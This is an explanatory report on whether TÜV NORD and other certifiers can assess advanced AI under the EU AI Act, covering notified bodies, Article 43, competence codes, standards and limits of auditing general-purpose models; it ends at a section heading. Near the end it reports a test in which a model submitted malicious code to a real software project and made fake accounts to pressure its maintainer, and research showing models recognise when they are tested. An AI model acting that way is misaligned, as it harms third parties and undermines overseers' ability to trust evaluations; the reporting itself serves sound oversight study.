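# Can certifiers such as TÜV NORD meaningfully assess advanced AI?

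## What do TÜV NORD and its peers do, and when must AI pass through them?

TÜV NORD is a German company that tests and certifies vehicles, machines, industrial plants and other products for paying clients. It now also sells certification for AI and, like the rest of its industry, wants a role in enforcing the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems. Critics doubt that such companies have the staff, methods and independence to judge advanced AI. The certifiers answer that independent testing is better than letting developers check their own systems.

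The Act doesn't require an outside certifier for most of the uses it treats as high-risk, or for any general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

### The companies and who pays them

TÜV stands for *Technischer Überwachungsverein*, or technical inspection association. Factory owners set up the first of these associations in the nineteenth century to inspect steam boilers, which were prone to exploding. Their successors, including TÜV NORD, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, are separate companies. "TÜV body" here means any one of these companies. The TÜV-Verband, the association that represents them in politics, does not certify anything itself.

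TÜV NORD and its peers are large businesses, and AI is a small part of what they do. TÜV NORD took in about €1.79 billion in 2025 and employed 15,582 people on average, according to its accounts and management report for the year, *Konzernabschluss, Konzernlagebericht und Bestätigungsvermerk*. TÜV Rheinland's revenue was €2.98 billion, according to its *2025 Annual Results* (2026). TÜV NORD's entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), describes six business units whose work ranges from car inspections and driving tests to mining, staff training and IT security. It lists commercial activity as the group's main source of funds. The manufacturer that wants a certificate usually orders and pays for the test.

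### What TÜV NORD sells for AI

TÜV NORD's service page names one AI certification standard, ISO/IEC 42001. This international standard covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and which processes they follow. On 30 January 2026 the British and Dutch accreditation authorities, UKAS and RvA, presented TÜV NORD with accreditations for the standard, which means both authorities consider the company competent and impartial enough to certify against it. The group plans to issue these certificates worldwide. They are voluntary, and TÜV NORD tells customers that a certificate does not replace any conformity assessment (a check against legal requirements) that an individual AI system may need.

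The group also trains people through its academy, which offers qualifications such as AI Manager (TÜV) and Prompt Engineer (TÜV). TÜV NORD Akademie's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) lists a seminar on AI Act duties and on building a management system to ISO 42001. TÜVIT, the group's IT security subsidiary, helps companies work out whether the Act affects them and offers to act as an independent tester of AI systems.

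In 2024 TÜV NORD announced a plan to develop tests for large language models. The heise online article *TÜV Nord develops test methods for AI and LLMs* reported that chief executive Dirk Stenkamp wanted the group to be a pioneer in test methods. It listed one-sided training, ways around a model's built-in limits, and vulnerability to attack as the kinds of fault at issue. According to the article, no single test could cover all of these, and nobody yet had a way to prevent prompt injection, in which someone's instructions to a model override its safeguards. A tester could, however, grade a system in each area and then approve or rule out particular uses.

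This work has not publicly produced a named test. As of December 2026, TÜV NORD's service page describes assessments of the security, reliability and robustness of AI systems in general terms, and lists no test method for language models. The innovation chapter of the management report, which the board completed on 27 February 2026, does not mention one either. It gives a monitoring system for fairground rides as its example of successful AI work. The work may well be continuing privately, perhaps at the TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of TÜV companies that started in Berlin in 2023 to develop methods and standards for testing safety-critical AI.

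### From a law to a CE mark

A certifier's verdict has legal force only as one step in a longer process. The EU uses this process for products from toys to lifts, and now also for AI.

Lawmakers write requirements in general terms. For high-risk AI systems, these cover risk management, the quality of training data, technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. European standards organisations then write harmonised standards that supply the technical detail. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

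For some products, the manufacturer then carries out the conformity assessment alone, under a procedure called internal control. For others, the law requires a notified body, which is a certifier that an EU member state has designated for assessments under that law. Certifiers usually show their competence through accreditation, which a single authority grants in each country (DAkkS in Germany).

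An accreditation covers only one kind of work. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work at DAkkS, explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that bodies certifying management systems qualify under EN ISO/IEC 17021-1, which does not on its own establish that they can assess a technical system. Bodies that certify products qualify under EN ISO/IEC 17065, which the European association of accreditation authorities prefers for the AI Act's notified-body procedure. So TÜV NORD's British and Dutch accreditations to certify management systems under ISO/IEC 42001 do not make it a notified body for AI.

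If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products and four for other high-risk uses. The provider, meaning the company that markets the system under its own name, then signs an EU declaration of conformity, takes responsibility for compliance, and affixes the CE marking. A buyer can't tell from the marking alone whether an outsider examined the system, and has to look for a notified body's identification number beside it.

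### Who checks what under Article 43

Article 43 of the AI Act specifies who does the checking. EU lawmakers revised it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI ("the 2026 amendment"). The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the changes within the full text of the Act.

Only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment, so a provider must first establish whether its system is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. A system on that list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that judgement itself and must document it. AI also counts as high-risk if it is a product covered by one of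 the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third-party assessment of the product.

Biometric systems are those that identify people remotely, sort them into categories by their biometric data, or recognise emotions. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards, or the common specifications that the Commission can adopt as a substitute, may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body. If neither exists, or if the provider has applied the standards only in part, it must use a notified body. The notified body assesses the AI system's technical documentation and the provider's quality management system, meaning its documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. It returns later for surveillance. The provider may choose any notified body, except that a public market surveillance authority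 does the assessment for systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities.

In its 2026 amendment, the European Union postponed the rules, citing the late arrival of standards as one reason. If neither standards nor common specifications are ready when the duties begin, every provider of a new high-risk biometric system will need an outside assessment.

For the other uses listed in Annex III, from critical infrastructure and schools to hiring, border control and the courts, the provider follows the internal control procedure, which doesn't involve a notified body. The Commission can change the rules to require one, but it must first consider how well internal control is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

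For **AI in regulated products**, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, and whoever carries out that procedure also checks the AI Act's requirements. Adding AI to a product does not by itself require a third-party assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards, and the manufacturer keeps that option if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI requirements.

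Jacobs and colleagues find weaknesses in this borrowing from product law. The product laws mostly predate the AI Act, and legislators sorted products by risk without considering what AI might add. For example, most custom-made medical devices need no notified body under medical device law, even when they are in a high-risk class, so AI inside them falls outside the AI Act's high-risk category. The 2026 amendment does not close this gap.

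The final text better addresses another of the DAkkS staff's complaints. Several product procedures involve no audit of the manufacturer's quality management system, although a one-off inspection is weak evidence about a system that keeps learning or behaves unpredictably, and much then depends on how the organisation responds. The Commission's original proposal would have added the audit but dropped a provision on examining the AI system. The DAkkS staff warned that this would in some cases reverse the problem, because the AI system would go unexamined. The final text keeps both the audit and the provision on examining the system.

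If the provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, the system needs a new assessment. Changes in a continuously learning system do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the original documentation.

### The dates, and what happened to machinery

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. Systems of a type already on the market before the relevant date need no assessment until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

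Delay means lost or later business for certifiers. In a report published months before the amendment passed, TÜV NORD listed slow implementation of the AI Act as a commercial risk because clients might postpone projects. It also expected more AI regulation to bring new work.

After a political fight over exempting whole sectors, the amendment also moved machinery into the part of Annex I that already held cars and aircraft. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in that part. The Commission must instead add corresponding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Jacobs and colleagues note that this regulation already requires third-party assessment of machine-learning components that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A TÜV body may therefore still examine such a machine, but under the Machinery Regulation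 rather than the AI Act.

### One model, three products

Suppose a developer licenses a general-purpose model that handles text and images, and builds three products on it: a tool that ranks job applicants, a camera system that recognises people entering a stadium, and software that flags possible tumours on medical scans.

The recruitment tool is an Annex III use outside biometrics. From 2 December 2027, the developer must review its own procedures and documentation, sign the declaration, affix the CE marking and register the tool in an EU database before selling it. No TÜV body has to assess the tool, though the developer can buy a voluntary certificate.

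The stadium system has the same date but falls under a different rule. The developer may again do the check itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards, but otherwise it needs a notified body.

The scan reader is regulated as a medical device, and diagnostic software of this kind generally already needs assessment by a notified body. From 2 August 2028, that body will also assess it against the AI Act's requirements. A certifier designated only for medical devices may do this for now if the authorities have already checked it against some of the AI Act's competence and independence rules, but it must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

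Whether an AI system must go through a certifier depends on its use and on whether a product law already required one, not on the capability of the underlying model. An applicant whom the ranking tool wrongly rejects may suffer serious harm from a system that no outsider has assessed.

No one certifies the model itself, either. Article 43 covers high-risk AI systems, while providers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act. They must document their models and, for the most powerful ones, test them and reduce the risks they find. They answer to the AI Office, a department of the Commission. In TÜV NORD's *More transparency* (2025), TÜVIT's AI expert Thora Markert says that a general-purpose system can also count as high-risk, and that its provider must then have independent third parties such as TÜVIT test it "if necessary". Article 43 requires this third-party testing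 only for some biometric systems and some regulated products.

The amendment brings certifiers a little closer to the large AI developers. When the same company or corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and a system built on it, the AI Office generally supervises the system. If that system needs a third-party assessment, the Commission must entrust it to notified bodies, which act on the Commission's behalf and are paid by the provider. These assessments would mainly cover biometric systems, because national authorities still supervise most regulated products.

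Lawmakers evidently expect notified bodies to assess the newest technology. The amendment lists codes that define which kinds of AI a certifier may assess. One code covers generative AI systems, including those built on general-purpose models, and another covers emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Certifiers can combine these with codes for biometric uses or for particular product laws. No code covers a general-purpose model on its own.

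## Are there enough certifiers with the expertise to assess AI?

Member states may have designated too few notified bodies to carry out the outside assessments that the AI Act requires of some companies, and those bodies may have too few people who understand machine learning. New laws and quicker paperwork could ease the shortage of bodies fairly soon. The shortage of specialists may take longer to ease, and there is much less public evidence about it.

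### Accredited, but not yet designated

It isn't clear how many notified bodies member states have designated under the AI Act, or whether TÜV NORD is one of them. The authoritative list is NANDO, the Commission's database of notified bodies. Certifiers' announcements are a poor substitute because they often concern accreditation, which is only a step towards designation.

On 10 March 2026, DEKRA (2026), a German competitor of the TÜV bodies, announced that the Dutch accreditation authority, RvA, had accredited it for all three kinds of biometric AI that the Act treats as high-risk. It said it was "now authorized to conduct conformity assessment" on them. Two weeks later, the British certifier BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation from RvA for the same three kinds. Neither company mentions a designation, and under the 2026 amendment only a designated body may carry out the assessments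 that the Act requires. TÜV NORD is further from designation, since its RvA accreditation covers management systems.

The number of designated bodies is probably small. In May 2026 Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, said that designation could begin only after the EU and its member states had adopted implementing acts, perhaps in early 2027. TÜV SÜD says in an undated release that the procedures for designating notified bodies are "still ongoing". Some governments had not made clear who would run these procedures. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that tracks the Act's implementation, found the choice of national authorities clear in nine member states, partly clear in twelve and unclear in six.

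### The warnings from medical certifiers

Team-NB has warned of a shortage of certifiers at least three times since April 2025, though not always for the same reasons. In *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), published that April, the association feared that some member states would miss the August 2025 deadline for setting up designating authorities. A certifier can't apply for designation until its country has passed the necessary law, and the procedure then takes more time. Team-NB expected backlogs and saw a risk of "major disruption" to the market for medical software. It described the difficulties ahead as administrative and legal, and was not worried about its members' abilities because they had assessed AI in medical devices for years.

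In October 2025, Team-NB complained more about costs. In its *Contribution to the Call for Evidence*, a submission to the Commission, the association said that keeping legally qualified specialists was becoming considerably more expensive. It added that frequent rule changes had left some manufacturers poorly prepared, and that their incomplete files led to further rounds of review. Team-NB asked for rules that would let certifiers recover these costs, and questioned whether the requirements for staff qualifications needed to be so detailed.

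Team-NB gave its May 2026 warning while lawmakers were finishing the amendment. It pointed out that lawmakers were giving medical devices one extra year after almost two years had passed "largely unused". If designation began in early 2027, authorities would have to designate the certifiers, and the certifiers would have to assess the devices, all in less than two years. Team-NB expected bottlenecks towards the deadline and, if policy did not change, expected implementation of the Act to fail for medical devices.

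Team-NB's members went through a similar process under the EU's 2017 medical device regulations, which required existing notified bodies to apply for designation again. Manufacturers then needed new certificates from those that were redesignated. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for many devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk class, partly because notified bodies lacked capacity. In its October submission, Team-NB said these difficulties had put enforcement and patients' access to new devices at risk, but it gave no figures for applications or waiting times.

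The first queue for certification should be shorter under the AI Act than it was under the medical device regulations. Many medical products already on sale needed new certificates, but the AI Act exempts existing types of system until their design changes significantly. How much shorter the queue is will depend on how often developers redesign their software.

### The certifiers blame the state

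The TÜV companies make the same complaint about governments, with more emphasis on accreditation. In its June 2026 position paper, *Akkreditierungs-Readiness als Voraussetzung für einen funktionierenden EU-Binnenmarkt*, the TÜV-Verband argues that a fully competent certifier may still have to wait because its national accreditation authority isn't accepting applications yet, hasn't finished its assessment criteria, or lacks assessors. Meanwhile, equally qualified certifiers in better-prepared countries can start selling assessments.

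EU law already lets a certifier apply to another country's authority if its own doesn't offer the accreditation it needs. But according to the TÜV-Verband, it is unclear who decides that the accreditation isn't available at home, and whether the certifier must first wait for its own authority to admit it. The association wants certifiers to have an automatic right to apply abroad. It also wants each authority to publish which accreditations it can deliver, with realistic timetables. A certifier that applied abroad would still face the full assessment.

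This account of the delay has good support. When the European Union postponed the high-risk rules, it cited delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment frameworks, as well as the missing standards. DEKRA and BSI also show that certifiers can obtain accreditation where an authority is ready to grant it.

The argument does less to show that the certifiers themselves were ready. The position paper covers new EU product laws in general, with the AI Act as one example, and names no certifier that was ready to assess AI but had to wait. The authorities could easily have been slow and the certifiers underprepared at the same time.

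### What the 2026 amendment does about it

The amendment lets a certifier seeking designation under both the AI Act and a product law submit one application and go through one combined assessment. Certifiers that already hold a product designation can also use this single application procedure. A certifier that works under several product laws needs to apply only once, and its AI designation then covers all of them.

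This works only where the product law provides for a combined procedure, and it doesn't help a certifier that wants to assess only biometric systems. By default, the authority that designates certifiers under the product law also handles the application. An authority used to judging lift certifiers may therefore have to judge their knowledge of AI.

Certifiers that are designated for products but not yet for AI may assess the AI in those products if authorities have already checked them against four paragraphs of the AI Act's Article 31, which sets the requirements for notified bodies. The 2024 version of the Act already allowed this, with no end date. The 2026 amendment tightened the rules in the long run by requiring these certifiers to apply for full designation by 28 January 2028.

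A certifier that qualifies for this temporary power can now assess the medical scan reader from the earlier example, but the scan reader doesn't need to comply with the AI Act until 2 August 2028, six months after the certifier's deadline for applying. The amendment's preamble describes the power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would run out in January 2028. The binding article sets a deadline for the application but doesn't cover what happens while it is pending.

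If the preamble is right, a certifier that applies on the last day has about six months to obtain its designation before manufacturers must have their AI assessed, and it could not assess AI under the Act during that time. A careful manufacturer would go to a certifier well before 2028, or choose one that already has its AI designation.

The temporary power does not help the developer of the stadium camera system, because it covers only AI in regulated products, and biometric systems are not on that list. Unless the developer has fully applied harmonised standards, it will need a certifier designated under the AI Act itself from 2 December 2027. If designation starts when Team-NB estimates it could, certifiers will have less than a year to be designated and carry out the first assessments. DEKRA and BSI have a head start because their accreditation is the usual evidence of competence.

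A developer can avoid the queue by launching before the deadline, because existing types of system are exempt. A shortage of certifiers would then mainly hurt newcomers and companies that update their systems.

### Does anyone test their knowledge of AI?

Two of the four paragraphs in the Article 31 condition, paragraphs 10 and 11, concern competence, and the others concern independence. A notified body must have the "requisite competence in the specific field" and enough in-house expertise to judge the work it subcontracts. It must also have permanent access to enough technical and scientific staff with experience and knowledge of the relevant types of AI systems, data and data computing.

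The law requires certifiers to have AI knowledge but doesn't specify how many specialists are enough, what qualifications they need or how an authority should test them. It also doesn't require a trial assessment.

Under the temporary power, the proof of a certifier's competence is the assessment that led to its existing product designation. An authority that approved a certifier for pressure equipment ten years ago had little reason to ask about machine learning. Read strictly, the amendment would exclude that certifier until an authority had checked its AI staff, but a lenient authority might accept the old assessment of its general competence.

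Jacobs and colleagues, the DAkkS staff who examined the Act's procedures, are more confident. They conclude that the requirements on certifiers under the various product laws are well suited to the AI Act. Most procedures require accreditation as a product certifier, which covers both technical and organisational questions. Where accreditation for management systems is enough, additional rules require auditors to know the product well enough to make professional judgements about it. But an auditor who knows boats or radios well may not know machine learning. Their conclusion is also about the written requirements, not the people certifiers employ.

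### The competence codes

The amendment's list of codes for kinds of AI, in Annex XIV, could have set a more specific test. A certifier names the codes it wants when it applies. Codes beginning with AIP refer to product laws, AIB codes refer to biometric systems, and AIH codes describe the technology. The European Union intended the combination of codes to ensure that notified bodies are "fully competent" for the systems they assess.

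To assess the stadium system, a certifier would need AIB 0201, for remote biometric identification, and a technology code. Because the developer built the system on a general-purpose model, that code is probably AIH 0301, which covers generative AI and systems based on such models. If the system used an ordinary image-recognition model, the code would be AIH 0204, for machine learning on images and video. The scan reader would need AIP 0111, for medical devices, and probably AIH 0301 as well.

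The codes are most detailed for older technology. Conventional machine learning has five codes, divided by the type of data or by whether the system learns from its environment, while generative AI has one. A certifier with experience of image generators would apply for the same code as one that had worked only on chatbots, although the two kinds of system can fail in very different ways.

AIH 0401, the code for agentic AI and other emerging technologies, is broader still, but it applies only where no other code does. Many agents run on general-purpose models, which already have their own code (AIH 0301), so a certifier may not know whether it needs that code, AIH 0401 or both. The Commission can add or split codes as the technology changes.

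The annex attaches no requirements to any of these codes. A certifier must meet Article 31 for the kinds of AI it names. It normally shows this with an accreditation certificate. A certifier without one must supply other documentary evidence under the original Article 29, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), an unofficial site for EU legislation. The national authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states. The notification must include the types of AI concerned and an attestation of competence, according to Springlex's *Article 30 Notification procedure* (2024).

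Accreditation authorities therefore largely decide what a certifier must demonstrate for AIH 0301 or AIH 0401. RvA has evidently settled on some requirements for biometric systems, but neither DEKRA's announcement nor BSI's describes how RvA examined their staff. Further guidance may help. The Commission's original proposal for the amendment, available on the EU parliaments' document exchange IPEX, lists guidelines on certifiers' competences and on how they obtain designation.

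### How many specialists do they have?

There is little public evidence about the people who would assess AI. TÜV NORD's workforce of more than 15,000 includes people who inspect cars and conduct driving tests, so its size is weak evidence of AI expertise. In its position paper, the TÜV-Verband gives no figures for AI specialists, vacancies or salaries at its member companies. Without such figures, outsiders can't confirm either the critics' claim that certifiers lack experts or the industry's assurance that it is ready.

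In an April 2025 submission, Team-NB claimed "substantial expertise". That is plausible for the kinds of AI that medical certifiers already assess, but the claim is weaker evidence of expertise in generative systems or agents. In a submission six months later, the association complained about the cost of specialists and questioned how detailed the qualification rules should be. Certifiers have a legitimate interest in avoiding pointless paperwork, but looser qualification rules would make it harder to answer people who doubt their expertise.

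Specialists also need data to assess AI. Team-NB expects certifiers will often have to examine developers' training and test data, which requires secure access and data-protection agreements that both sides may find too demanding. To run their own tests, certifiers need good datasets that the developer did not supply, and Team-NB lists the availability of such datasets as a critical challenge.

Accreditation authorities may be short of experts too. The TÜV-Verband lists a lack of expertise and a shortage of assessors among the reasons an authority might be unable to process an application. DAkkS has at least some specialists, including Jacobs. Authorities elsewhere in the EU will probably have to recruit from the same pool of experts as the certifiers they are meant to check.

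## Can an audit against standards assess a general-purpose model?

An audit against standards is not enough to assess a general-purpose model, at least for now. No European harmonised standard covers general-purpose models, and the certificates that TÜV NORD and TÜV AUSTRIA describe apply to either the organisation behind an AI system or an application with a defined use. Auditors can still learn useful things about a model's developer and test products built on the model.

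### Two certificates for one chatbot

Suppose a travel company licenses a language model from an AI developer and uses it to run a chatbot that answers customers' questions about bookings and refunds.

The travel company could pay to be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. TÜV NORD's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* describes a two-stage audit. Auditors first learn about the organisation and its AI systems and judge whether it is ready. They then check whether the company has put its management system into practice and whether the system works. This covers responsibilities, risk assessment, how staff manage data and maintain models, and when a person can step in. Auditors return regularly, and the company must renew the certificate after three years.

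This certificate shows that auditors found the company's procedures for handling the chatbot's mistakes to be working. A customer still can't tell from it how often the chatbot invents a refund rule, or whether a hostile user could get it to reveal someone else's booking. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate for a chatbot. Auditors may look at test results, but mainly to see whether the company tests its systems and acts on what it finds.

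A product certificate would cover a stated version of this chatbot for a stated use. The certifier might ask it a thousand refund questions with known answers, try to extract other customers' data, and compare the results with a pass mark. A good result would be evidence about the refund chatbot, but not about the same model giving medical advice or writing code. To find out whether staff would notice a fault that appeared after an update, the certifier would also have to examine the company.

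Good management helps, because a company that monitors its chatbot will probably find such a fault sooner. But on its page, TÜV NORD promises more trust in "the responsible use of your AI systems", which a buyer could easily mistake for an assessment of the systems themselves.

### What the European standards cover

The first European standard for the AI Act is also about the organisation. CEN and CENELEC, the two standards bodies that wrote EN 18286, describe it in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) as a standard for the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026.

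For now, the developer of the stadium camera system must use a notified body. To choose internal control instead, the developer must apply standards for the system itself, on matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. When CEN-CENELEC published EN 18286, it said the wider set of standards, including those on risk management, cybersecurity and logging, was still to come.

Finishing that set would not produce a standard for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the work as covering the requirements for high-risk systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates systems according to their risks but general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

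Model developers can instead show that they meet their duties, which became enforceable on 2 August 2026, by following a voluntary code of practice. In the preamble to its 2026 amendment, the European Union notes that such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. A certifier could audit a developer against the code, but the audit would not have the legal force of an assessment against a harmonised standard.

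CEN and CENELEC's technical report *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024) reviews existing methods and separates the certification of management systems from testing and product certification. Its section on testing general-purpose models takes up less than one of its 50 pages. The report sets no requirements that a model could pass or fail.

The standards bodies have also been working under time pressure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional measures that let them skip the final vote on a draft if the consultation goes well, and address any comments from the consultation in the next version. Certifiers may therefore have to audit against a standard with known, unfixed problems. Outsiders also have trouble following the work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency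 around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness in November 2026.

### Why general-purpose models are hard to certify

A boiler inspector knows what the boiler is for and what pressure it must withstand, but a general-purpose model has **no single intended use**. The model behind the refund chatbot may also tutor children, summarise court files and write software. The AI Act largely avoids this problem by having systems assessed for their stated purpose. That is a reasonable way to assess the refund chatbot, but it misses undeclared uses.

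For example, an employer might start using an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants. This changes the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one, so the employer becomes the provider and takes on the provider's legal duties. Under the amended Article 25, the original developer must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. But the developer is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer could then be responsible for a system it cannot examine properly.

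**Behaviour also changes.** Developers often update their models several times a year, and even an unchanged model can behave differently when a customer gives it new instructions, documents or tools. A certifier can limit the certificate to one version and set-up, and test again after each significant change. This is sound in principle, but repeated testing could become expensive, and a certificate might soon apply to a version that nobody uses.

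There is also **no agreed pass mark for dangerous capabilities**. The travel company and its certifier could agree on an acceptable share of wrong refund answers, but there is no such agreement on how much help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon makes a model too dangerous to release. A low score may also understate what a model can do, since a more skilled tester might get more out of it.

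The EU's code of practice leaves developers to define their own risk tiers and justify which risks they accept. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own criteria, but that doesn't show the criteria were strict enough.

Other parts of the code suit certifiers better. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by DG CNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, examines the commitment on who manages the most serious risks. Developers must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring risk management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. An auditor with experience of ISO/IEC 42001 could probably check much of this.

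Finally, certifiers may have **limited access to the model**. Under Annex VII of the Act, which sets out the notified-body procedure, the certifier examines the technical documentation and, where relevant, the training and test data. It can see the trained model and its parameters only if other reasonable means of checking have failed, and must give reasons for its request.

The company seeking the certificate may not have the model's parameters. If the stadium developer licenses its model, the amended Act requires the developer and the supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed for compliance. The amendment adds fines for breaking this rule. The access should reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art, but the rule doesn't specify how deep it must be.

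### Examining both the system and the organisation

Jacobs and colleagues consider a one-off inspection inconclusive for a system that keeps learning or behaves unpredictably. For instance, feedback from a system's own decisions may make it increasingly biased after it has passed. This is a good reason to use both product tests and management audits.

An audit of the organisation has the opposite weakness, because procedures can look good on paper and it takes time to see whether staff follow them. Jacobs and colleagues therefore want certifiers to examine both the system and the organisation, then keep monitoring under real operating conditions.

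Their article concerns high-risk systems, but its argument about unpredictable behaviour applies at least as well to large language models. The argument also exposes a weakness in internal control, the procedure for the recruitment tool in the earlier example. The provider checks its own quality management system once, with no equivalent of a notified body's surveillance.

Jacobs and colleagues found a gap in how the draft amendment handled product laws that allow a procedure based entirely on quality assurance. Under the draft, a notified body following that procedure could have approved a product without any mandatory test or inspection of its AI.

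In a position paper, BSI (2026) objected to the same part of the draft. It warned that notified bodies would no longer be able to review or test datasets, so bias and missing data might go unnoticed.

In the final Article 43(3), lawmakers kept both the audit and the examination of the system, and added the Annex VII provisions on later surveillance. On paper, regulated products that go to a notified body now get all three checks that Jacobs and colleagues wanted.

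The depth of the examination will still vary. A notified body can ask the provider for more evidence or further tests, but it is required to run its own tests only if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. A certifier that knows little about language models may be satisfied too easily. Jacobs and colleagues caution that a completed assessment often does not prove that a system meets every mandatory safety requirement.

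### What certifiers can offer

TÜV AUSTRIA already sells a certificate for AI applications themselves. Its auditors first go through the catalogue of requirements, then study documents and interview staff. Next, they inspect the machine-learning components and their protection against manipulation. The company returns for an annual monitoring audit and recertifies the application after three years.

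The scheme has 56 categories of checks. Twenty-one cover secure software development and protection against manipulation, 14 cover data protection, and 9 cover ethical requirements. The other 12 cover the functional side of the AI, including how the developer collects data, chooses and tests the model, and handles errors.

TÜV AUSTRIA's certificate confirms that an application is robust, safe and suitable for defined uses, but the scheme accepts only supervised learning models. These models learn from examples labelled with the right answer, such as medical scans that doctors have marked as showing a tumour or not. A tester can set aside some labelled scans and count the model's mistakes on them. TÜV AUSTRIA says it started with these models because they address clearly defined problems and can be formally interpreted and validated.

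A large language model doesn't fit this description well. It learns mostly by predicting the next piece of text in a collection of documents, and many of its answers can't be checked against a single correct one. TÜV AUSTRIA plans to add other kinds of machine learning to its scheme. For now, the scheme is good evidence that a TÜV body can test a narrow application, and its limited scope suggests that the company knows general-purpose models need different methods.

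BSI argues in its position paper that certifiers should have a larger role and that third-party assessment should be "a core part of GPAI [general-purpose AI] oversight". Notified bodies would carry out the technical assessments, while the AI Office would coordinate and enforce. BSI cites certifiers' long experience with complex products and the rules on their independence. It also warns that the AI Office is still building its staff and could become a bottleneck.

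The point about capacity is fair, because a single office would struggle to assess many systems quickly. But BSI would gain business from this arrangement, and its paper contains no test method or pass mark for a general-purpose model. BSI also acknowledges that AI assessments require competences and procedures that certifiers did not need under older product laws.

### The AI Office's small share of assessments

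BSI got some of what it asked for. The Commission's draft said the AI Office "may entrust" certain assessments to notified bodies. The new Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for these assessments and says the Commission "shall entrust" them to notified bodies. If a notified body does the work badly, the Commission can withdraw the task immediately. BSI also asked for criteria for choosing among notified bodies, but the article still has none.

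Very few systems will need such an assessment. The article applies only to high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises and that already need an outside assessment under Article 43. The AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own model and those that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

In practice, that leaves mainly biometric systems, such as software a developer builds on its own model to recognise emotions in people's voices. Article 75(1e) does not require an assessment of a general chatbot, however capable its model is.

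### What specialist evaluators do differently

Governments and developers mostly rely on specialists to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available. These specialists usually start from a possible harm, such as a model breaking into computer systems, rather than from a standard. They give the model tools and a realistic task, then study what it does.

One such test went wrong in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. An audit of Anthropic's procedures would probably not have revealed this behaviour. However, the test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so evaluators could also benefit from the process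 checks that certifiers do well.

Some researchers want to combine the two approaches. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes that independent auditors verify developers' safety and security claims and assess their systems and practices. Auditors would have deep, secure access to confidential information. The four proposed levels of assurance range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification meant to hold up even if someone tries to deceive the auditors. The proposal resembles the combination that Jacobs and colleagues recommend but would give auditors far more access than notified bodies normally get. Auditors would still need agreed standards to judge developers against.

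Even when testers have full access, a model may recognise that it is being tested, a problem boiler inspectors don't have. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of records from tests and from real use. The best models could tell them apart much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

The UK AI Security Institute found signs of the same problem when it replayed the July scenario (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer, they may behave better when they suspect a test, or both. These two trends alone can't show how much each contributed. The link between a model's beliefs and its behaviour isn't simple either, since telling Mythos 5 that its target was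 a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks.

This matters for any certificate that depends on a model's behaviour in tests. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar when it detected emissions tests and cut emissions while they lasted, so the cars passed. Volkswagen's engineers programmed that deliberately, whereas a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. If a new version of a model scores better than the last, a certifier would need evidence that it also behaves better in normal use.

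More realistic tests would help, but the July test shows that they can put real people and systems at risk. Certifiers could also study records of how the model behaves in normal use, much as Jacobs and colleagues recommend for other reasons. But they would then find some dangerous behaviour only after the model was on the market.

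## Can a certifier paid by its client judge impartially?

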